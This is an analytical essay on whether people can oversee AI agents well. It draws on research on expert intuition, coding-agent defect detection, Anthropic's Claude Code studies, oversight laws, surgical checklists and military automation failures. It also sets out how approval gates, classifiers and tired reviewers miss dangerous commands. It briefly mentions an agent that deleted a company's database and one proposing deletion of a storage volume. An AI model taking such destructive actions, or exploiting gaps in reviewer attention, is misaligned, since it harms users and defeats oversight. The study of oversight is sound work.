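Their argument starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A situation provides a cue, the cue brings up something stored in memory, and that memory provides the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is using the same sort of recognition as anyone who notices that a friend looks tired. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes fire commanders making decisions this way.

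If intuition is recognition, it depends on having cues to recognise. Kahneman and Klein call a setting a high-validity environment when observable cues have a stable link to what happens next, or to the results of actions. A burning building, for example, very probably gives some early sign that it is about to collapse. Share prices are different, because any public information that predicted a price would already have moved it. Long-range political events are about as hard to predict, and the experts whose forecasts Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker players can learn which bets are good even though they cannot know the next card.

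People also need a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The time this takes varies widely. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, while a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either.

Answers also come to mind for people without skill, and they feel the same as skilled ones. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5, but about half the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do about 90 per cent at some less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and redundant. At the approval gate, the volume's name and the agent's note both suggest that the volume is a leftover test copy. If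 the agent also chose the name, the engineer has only one independent piece of evidence.

We can judge an intuition by asking where the person learned it. This test seems right to me, and Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that others had proposed it before them. But their paper gives no figure for how valid an environment has to be, or how quick the feedback. Firefighting and predicting share prices are easy to classify, but a job that has existed for two years, and whose results few employers record, is much harder.

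### Misleading feedback and uneven expertise

In some environments, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked", people learn the wrong lessons from experience. For example, an early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing. The predictions kept coming true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

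Suppose an engineer overseeing an AI agent distrusts its long jobs and keeps halting them halfway. Half-finished changes often break things, so the engineer sees a broken system after nearly every halt and concludes that the agent was going wrong each time. More practice would only make the engineer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

Expertise also varies from task to task within a profession, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated" expertise. Auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Both the analyst and the clients find it hard to see where the analyst's skill ends.

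This makes it risky to infer from someone's profession that their intuition will be reliable for a particular task. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies the 2009 conditions to the evaluation of AI systems and suggests that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet them. That is plausible for diagnosis, but an earlier review by James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein rely on, listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the professionals whose experience had not given them good judgment. Knowing how patients fall ill is also different from knowing how a diagnostic program goes wrong, so even an excellent diagnostician may lack reliable intuition about the program's errors.

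### Knowing the task and knowing how the AI fails

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is correct, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. An overseer can have either kind of expertise without the other. In the study, twelve people with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers. Many regraded the answers one by one, which allowed about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Although the participants knew the subject, they afterwards asked for, among other things, more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its grades.

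An older experiment shows the reverse case. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled boxes as defective or not. The right answers were random, so workers could not learn to inspect the boxes themselves, but they could learn when Marvin erred, for example on every box that was both blue and square. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so a worker who always accepted would on average earn nothing (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers found out after every box whether they had been right, and they learned when to distrust Marvin.

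Real overseers work in messier conditions, and knowledge of the task may matter more for them. In the most relevant recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch, in the other two. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

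Beginners in Python found and fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference, which ought to worry a company that chooses its overseers from the people who use agents most. Using an agent every day gives people practice at getting work out of it, but not at catching its errors unless they find out about them.

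### Whether the cues are visible and stable

An AI system's mistake may give no sign until someone looks for it, whereas firefighters can feel a weakened roof underfoot. In one of the silent-defect tasks, the agent's program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task didn't expose the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it, because the balance would not be zero.

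In 65 of the 71 silent-defect attempts with a recorded result, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but often they reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 attempts, and misread it in five of those. Most failures therefore happened because participants had no evidence from which to recognise the defect. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 75 per cent in another, so an overall catch rate from this study is not a reliable estimate for coding agents in general.

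Those who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and they spent a larger share of their time not typing. That looks more like deliberate reasoning than intuition. They also took far longer than the ninety seconds that the engineer with the full disk had.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, at least when compared with that person's usual rating. Better displays may not fix the overconfidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident,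 but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

AI systems nonetheless fail in patterns, and people can learn some of them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people descriptions of where a language model was strong and weak on exam questions. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when it would be wrong. Their prediction accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent on general facts but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit. The evidence is encouraging but not strong, because everyone saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and most participants were doctoral students in the field or their friends.

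They learned about GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. Stringham and colleagues also looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 38 per cent of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11 per cent. I would guess that this trend has continued. If so, overseers of better models have fewer errors to catch, but those errors also follow less of a pattern that overseers could learn.

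### Whether errors are frequent enough, and whether anyone finds out

In the earlier invented example, each of the five engineers encountered about 24 harmful commands a year. At that rate, an engineer would need more than eight years to see 200, even if someone pointed out every one.

An engineer who approves or refuses an AI's commands usually doesn't find out whether the decision was right. A refused command leaves no outcome to learn from, and the damage from an approved one may surface too late for anyone to trace it back to the approval. Usually nothing visible happens after an approval, so the engineer learns that approving is safe. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn from checking an AI assistant's work, leaves open whether judgment erodes when people use an assistant every day and don't notice its errors.

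Feedback seems to help where it is available. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants six tasks in two rounds of three, and showed them the results of their first three solutions before the second round began.

| Silent-defect attempts in which participants | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
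| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often as before, but they seem to have chosen better things to check and understood the results better. The number of defects fixed nearly doubled after one round of feedback, a large gain for so little teaching. Some of the gain may come from practice, because no comparison group did a second round without feedback. One participant also reported suspecting "a trap in the questions", which would wear off in a job where most of the agent's work is fine.

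The alertness that follows a visible failure may wear off very fast. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which is about right given that only six people were in the second group. But a real overseer would typically see dozens of correct actions between failures.

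### When the model changes

The neonatal nurses could spend years learning the signs of infection because infants' bodies stay much the same, but AI models can change within months. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and by August Anthropic was reporting safety tests of Opus 5.

A more accurate model can make an experienced overseer's results worse. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 per cent, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients. With 1,000 patients, the old version would make 50 errors. If those were all among younger patients, whose predictions the doctor always checked, the doctor could have caught every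 one. The new version would make only 20 errors, but the doctor would miss them all if they were among elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor no longer checks.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

In the example, the old version got 950 patients right and the new one gets 20 of those wrong, so C is 930/950, or about 0.98. The doctor is worse off even with a score that high. When the researchers retrained simple prediction models for bail, credit and hospital deaths on more data, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The original models were trained on only 200 examples, which probably exaggerates the change, and today's agents are a very different technology.

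They also tested an update in the box game. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent for some players. Those whose updated Marvin made new kinds of error did worse than players who kept the old one. These players had to learn the pattern of errors again, which they could do because they saw the right answer every time. An engineer who hears about a mistake once a month would take far longer, and might not know that the model had changed.

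Some warning signs remain reliable after a model is updated, though. Deleting a storage volume that someone wrote to two minutes ago is dangerous whichever model proposes it. An overseer's knowledge of databases, backups and credentials should therefore stay useful longer than a feel for one agent's habits. This is another reason to expect skill at the task to matter more than long experience with the AI.

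### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Two large studies by Anthropic appear at first to show overseers developing good instincts. Both draw on sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and use Claude to classify what happened because privacy rules keep researchers from reading them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between one prompt and the next), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as beginners approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and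 step in when something needs correcting. It concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

That reasonably describes how people change the way they work, but it is much less clear whether they also get better at noticing trouble. Someone who approves every step can object when asked for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, that the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action, and that software is unusually easy to test. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

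In 32 per cent of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons.

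Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task itself, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved the goal and there was some hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. The figures compare sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work and had similar value.

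| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success once trouble arose | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up with no code written once trouble arose | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough for most of it. People in software jobs did only slightly better than others, at 30 per cent compared with 26. Together with the Python experiment, these results are fairly good evidence that people steer an agent better when they know the task. The evidence is weaker because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that was going well may therefore have made its user look more expert.

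Neither study measures how well people catch harmful actions. That would require knowing how many harmful actions the agent attempted and how many the user stopped. Anthropic counted interruptions in one study and successful sessions in the other, and could not see what happened to the code afterwards. Code with a silent defect would help a session count as a success, because it passes the tests and passing tests are evidence of success. Steering an agent also gives users much better feedback than guarding against harmful actions does. Users usually know what they wanted and can see within minutes whether they have it, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong backup can appear to have done the job correctly.

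### A planted command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a third Anthropic study, which did measure how often people catch harmful actions. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

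Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue presumably explains part of the drop, but one would also expect it from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, since 50 harmless requests in a row give people practice only in approving.

The classifier also caught nearly everything the testers caught. Testers stopped only 6 (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so at that rate a person reviewing what the classifier had passed would add very little. The person might do better if the classifier had already removed the routine requests, but the study did not test this.

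There are reasons to discount the figures somewhat. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and the testers had no database of their own to lose. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. An engineer responsible for live bookings would surely look more carefully. Still, a clearly dangerous command is an easy test of intuition, and in ordinary use people approve 97 per cent of permission requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. Users can judge a plan by comparing it with what they want, which they know better than anyone, but to judge a permission request they often have to work out whether a line of code could do damage.

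Since August, the classifier has replaced most of these requests by default on several of Anthropic's plans, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This change may well be safer overall, but people will get less practice, and the decisions left to them will be the ones where practice would matter most.

### Green's critique and the replies

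Laws that require human oversight of algorithms assume that people can do it well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that nearly all the evidence contradicts this assumption. Some of these policies only forbid decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Others let officials depart from the algorithm, but people tend to override it in the wrong cases, as the bail studies found. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and don't rely on it too heavily. But Green argues that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its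 matches correct three times as often as they were.

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight does harm. It makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it shifts blame for failures onto front-line workers who had little power to prevent them. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it. Green would also require agencies to publish evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

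Gaube and colleagues, who defend human oversight, agree that overseers easily miss errors, can introduce errors of their own, and may be responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. But they argue that effectiveness depends on conditions an organisation can change, such as the overseers' skills, the information on their screens, the time they have and how clearly the work is divided. The child-abuse screeners who resisted faulty scores support this argument, and Green acknowledges that case. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish several things an overseer might do. Taking over when a system stops working is less demanding than spotting its errors, which is less demanding than intervening so well that person and machine together outperform either alone.

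The 2009 conditions help explain why both sides have evidence. Bail judges never learn what a jailed defendant would have done, so their poor overrides are no surprise. The screeners had information from the call that the score lacked, and could compare the two. Green's evidence comes from the conditions in which people usually oversee algorithms, so it doesn't prove that people can never do it well. But an approval gate without feedback is closer to the bail court than to the neonatal unit, so I think the burden of proof falls, as Green argues, on whoever claims that a particular group of overseers is effective.

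Part of the defenders' reply still holds, because some kinds of oversight offer better conditions for learning. Someone who reviews a month of logs, as a hospital's clinical safety officer might, sees many more failures than an engineer on one shift and often knows how they turned out, and so has a better chance of learning which cues matter. A company could also give its engineers the missing practice by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands among the real requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and telling the engineers immediately which ones they had missed. Nobody in these studies has tried this for long enough to show whether it produces lasting skill, and the company would have to update the exercises whenever a new model failed in new ways.

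## How time pressure and workload change the choice

Defenders of judgment and defenders of rules both cite time pressure as support. Klein's fire commanders had no time to compare options, while Hale and colleagues expect organisations to favour action rules when decision times are short. Both sides have evidence, mostly from operating rooms and the armed forces. A long queue of easy requests causes a different kind of strain, and the evidence on that is newer and much more limited.

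### Crisis checklists in the operating room

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery are fairly common in a large hospital, but an individual nurse or anaesthetist may rarely see one. When one happens, the team must remember steps its members seldom use and carry them out within minutes. The surgeon Atul Gawande says the profession believed for decades that such emergencies were too complex for a simple checklist to help.

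Gawande, Arriaga and their colleagues tested this in a simulated operating room. *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that 17 teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists worked through 106 staged crises, with another participant playing the surgeon. The teams came from one academic medical centre and two community hospitals. Each team had checklists available for a randomly selected half of its crises and worked from memory for the other half.

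Teams missed 6 per cent of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them. The gap barely changed after the researchers allowed for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and fatigue during the session. Every team did better with the checklists. Of the participants, 97 per cent said they would want the team to use the checklists if they were the patient in such a crisis.

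Each team worked both with and without the checklists, so the result cannot be due to better teams getting them. But the researchers counted steps, which checklists are designed to prompt, and no real patient's survival was at stake. The teams also faced crises that the checklists covered, and a crisis such as a stopped heart is usually obvious. The trial therefore shows that a checklist helps people carry out a known response, but it doesn't show that a checklist helps them work out what is wrong.

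A full disk on a live system is a fairly well-defined crisis too. The booking company could write a short checklist for it: enlarge the disk if possible, then delete old log files, and don't delete any storage volume until someone has confirmed that it is backed up elsewhere. The engineer would not have to work out these steps in the middle of the night, and might free enough space without the deletion the agent proposed.

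### Routine checklists in Ontario

Many hospitals also use a checklist at every operation, whether or not anything goes wrong. The best known is the World Health Organization's, which has 19 items. In a 2009 study of hospitals that introduced it, complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Almost 6,000 hospitals soon adopted it or expressed interest.

In the Canadian province of Ontario, the health ministry planned to publish how often each hospital used a surgical checklist, and the hospitals introduced them between 2008 and 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months of operations before the change with three months after it at 101 hospitals. The percentages and lengths of stay allow for differences in the patients and operations:

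| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications within 30 days | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Unplanned returns to the operating room | 1.94% | 1.78% |
| Average stay of inpatients | 5.11 days | 5.07 days |

The fall in deaths is small enough that it could be due to chance. If it was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, so the study does not show that routine checklists are useless. But a halving of deaths, as in 2009, would have been obvious across more than 200,000 operations. Returns to the operating room fell by more than chance would easily explain, while deep vein blood clots became more common.

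Hospitals reported using the checklists in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but Urbach and colleagues suspect that staff did not always use them properly. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial to accompany their study. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, a commentary in The Hospitalist drawn from that editorial, treats such figures with suspicion. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete, but this is weak evidence that the checklist prevents deaths, since staff may skip items when a patient is in the most danger.

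Training may also matter. Most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training. Ontario did not require such training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. People may also work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, which could have inflated the results of both the earlier studies and the simulation trial.

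The Ontario study and the trial of crisis checklists can both be right. A team in a crisis is at risk of forgetting something, so it has more reason to read the list than a team starting its fifth cataract operation of the day, which has already answered the same questions four times. About a fifth of the Ontario operations were on eyes, and most patients went home the same day, so a checklist could usually prevent little harm. This doesn't fully explain the Ontario result, because emergency patients showed no clear improvement either, and more than 4 per cent of them died.

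A checklist attached to every approval request would be much more like Ontario's than like the one for cardiac arrest. If the company's records showed that engineers always completed it, the company would know only that they had ticked the boxes.

### Comparing plans or recognising one

Armies have written procedures for making decisions. In the US Army's military decision-making process, the staff develop several plans, typically three, and score them on the same criteria before the commander chooses. In Hale and Swuste's terms, this is a process rule. The process is slow, and staffs often abbreviate it, but the doctrine of the early 2000s gave them little guidance on how to do so.

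In 1999 Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, proposed a planning method built on the recognition-primed decision model. The commander identifies a preferred plan at the start, and the staff spend their time testing and improving it:

| Formal process | Recognition-based method |
|---|---|
| Staff analyse the mission | Commander and staff analyse the mission and settle on one plan at the same time |
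| Staff develop several plans | Staff work out the details of that plan and look for flaws |
| Staff play out every plan against the enemy's likely moves | Staff play out the one plan |
| Staff score the plans on common criteria, and the commander chooses | No scoring, though staff may propose a plan that looks much better |
| Staff write the orders | Staff finish the orders, which they began while testing the plan |

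In the most rigorous test, Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and researcher, compared division-level planning groups that used a version of the recognition-based method with groups that used the Swedish army's version of the formal process. The recognition-based groups planned about 20 per cent faster. Their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while the formal groups followed the templates in current doctrine too closely. The Swedish army then adopted a version of the faster method.

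An American army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried the planning method in 2003 with a brigade staff of retired and serving officers, who had two days of training and five days of exercises. They estimated, without a timed comparison, that it took at least 30 per cent less time than the formal process. In Britain, Pascual and Henderson reported in 1997 that military commanders tend to decide by recognition. Later British experiments found that the planning method looked sensible, but this does not show that it produces better plans.

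These studies are reasonable evidence that experienced officers lose little by leaving out the comparison. The evidence would be stronger if it came from people with less stake in the result. Thunholm helped write the manual for the Fort Leavenworth test, and Klein's company prepared it. A 20 per cent saving matters most when planning takes hours. None of the studies could show which plans would have won a battle.

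Officers at Fort Leavenworth worried that they were rushing the analysis of the mission to get to the plan. They kept several tools from the formal process, such as written lists of tasks and assumptions. They also insisted on an optional exercise called a premortem, in which planners look for flaws that could make their plan fail. They did it in every round and moved it earlier each time. So even officers who liked planning by recognition wanted a procedure for challenging the first idea. Defenders of the formal process similarly argue that its analysis protects commanders from their own biases and prepares them for the quick decisions they must make later.

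Warship crews have to decide much faster than an army staff. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced people from American cruisers with Aegis, a system that tracks many aircraft and missiles at once. They reconstructed 14 real incidents containing 183 decisions. In 103 of these, the crew were working out what was happening, either by matching what they saw to something familiar or by building a story to explain it. When crews were choosing what to do, 95 per cent of the options they thought of came from recognition, and they compared options in only 5 per cent of the decisions.

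The crews mostly recognised which tactic applied under their rules of engagement, the navy's instructions on when to use force, so this is weaker support for Klein than it looks. They used judgment to decide what an approaching aircraft was, and the rules largely determined what to do about it. Following the rules saves time, but a crew that misidentifies the aircraft will quickly take the wrong action.

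### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The ship shot the airliner down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*, 290 people died.

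Captain Rogers had less than five minutes of the airliner's seven-minute flight to decide whether to fire on it, according to Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in an endorsement printed with the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). During that time, Rogers's ship was in a gun battle with one of its guns out of action, and at one point it turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over.

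Several things made the airliner look like an attacker. It was heading straight for the ship, was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure, and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Iranian F-14 fighters had recently moved to the same airfield, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. A crew member then picked up a military identification signal, possibly from a different aircraft, and announced that the plane was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room disputed this identification.

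A commander who recognises a situation is supposed to notice when expectations fail, as the fire captain did in the hot, quiet room. An airliner that has just taken off should be climbing, and this one was. But 20 to 30 seconds before the ship's captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending. Three others agreed, perhaps not independently, although the ship's sensors had recorded the height correctly. The climb should have cast doubt on the crew's judgment about the aircraft, but the mistaken reports seemed to confirm that judgment. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Pentagon leaders thought the stress of combat had probably contributed to the failure to identify the aircraft.

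Crowe doubted that the false report was decisive. The crew had first classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Crowe argued that the captain would have had to treat it the same way even if nobody had called it an F-14. The Navy had also clarified its rules after an earlier attack on the USS Stark, so that captains knew they did not have to wait to be shot at. Such a rule makes a crew less likely to act too late but more likely to fire on a harmless aircraft.

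Crowe concluded that the captain had acted reasonably. That verdict deserves some caution because Crowe was judging the armed forces' own conduct and had already described the event incorrectly in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

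The shootdown is poor evidence for either procedures or judgment, since the navy's rules and the crew's judgment both pointed towards firing. Crowe's remedies are more useful. He proposed that a designated officer confirm or reject important reports, especially ones that change the assessment just before the captain fires, and that the main display show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. The first is a process rule that leaves the decision to the captain. Reading a height from a screen takes a few seconds, so there was probably time for it in the 20 or 30 seconds that remained. According to Kahneman and Klein, the disaster led the US Navy to start a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

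### Patriot crews trained by rote drill

The Vincennes crew fired the missiles themselves. Crews of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can put it in an automatic mode, where it fires unless a person stops it. Their work is then more like overseeing an AI agent.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot missile units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine hit enemy ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

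The F/A-18 was lost after commanders had added a safeguard. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

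The standby setting was in effect an approval gate, and the officer took the units off standby without realising that this gave approval. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An engineer could make the same mistake with an agent if "continue" sometimes meant "show me the next step" and sometimes "run the command".

The army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews practised fixed routines, and their units assessed them on how well they performed them. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, which came close to teaching automation bias as official policy.

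Hawley concludes that people trained this way become "brittle", like the system's algorithms, and calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Both the crew and the algorithms handle the cases they were prepared for and fail when a case is ambiguous. If so, the crew adds very little protection, because it is likely to fail in the same situations as the machine.

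This explanation is convincing, but it comes from a case study, not a comparison of crews with different training. Hawley had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper, and people who predicted a failure may be too ready to see it as proof that they were right. The army also made mistakes besides rote drill, such as putting inexperienced people in key positions and moving them on before they became proficient. Hawley doesn't believe that judgment is an easy cure either. One general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and people are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then intervening well.

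Crews with the same training also shot down nine real missiles, and Hawley accepts that such engagements happen too fast for people to control each step. Drill seems to have served them well when the system classified the target correctly. This is probably why practised routines can look so good in the operating room and so bad here. The surgical teams usually knew what kind of crisis they had, and the list helped them respond to it, while the Patriot crews responded efficiently to a threat that did not exist.

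After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission. That prevented further mistakes of this kind, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. No more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. The engineer with ninety seconds faces a similar problem with escalation. A rule to ask someone senior is safe only if that person can answer in time, or if refusing while waiting does little harm.

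The army later taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when something unexpected happened, which is a reason to train people for surprises as well as routine operations.

### When the requests keep coming

Patriot crews spent most of their time waiting, but an engineer overseeing busy agents may have too much to do. The workload will grow as companies run more agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

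More requests for approval might seem safer, since a person looks at more of what the agent does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to argue that this can be wrong. The model assumes that a reviewer tires after a certain number of requests:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action. The load is the number of requests reviewed so far, and the capacity is the number that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls like this:

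| Request | Calculation | Chance of catching a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 25th | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 35th | 1 − 0.02 × 10 | 80% |
| 50th | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 50% |
| 65th and later | 1 − 0.02 × 40, the minimum | 20% |

Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the others went ahead without review. A dangerous action could therefore get through if the guard scored it too low or the tired reviewer approved it.

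| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions through, because harmless requests use up attention before the dangerous ones arrive. The best setting lets about 35 through.

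A rough calculation shows that the guard must do clearly better than chance, though it can still make many mistakes. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. By the formula, someone who reviews all 125 actions will miss about 52 per cent of the dangerous ones, or 43. Someone who reviews only 80 will miss about 36 per cent of the dangerous ones among them, and the guard will have let through any in the other 45. The total missed stays below 43 as long as those 45 include no more than 20 dangerous actions. If the guard had picked those 45 at random, they would include about 30.

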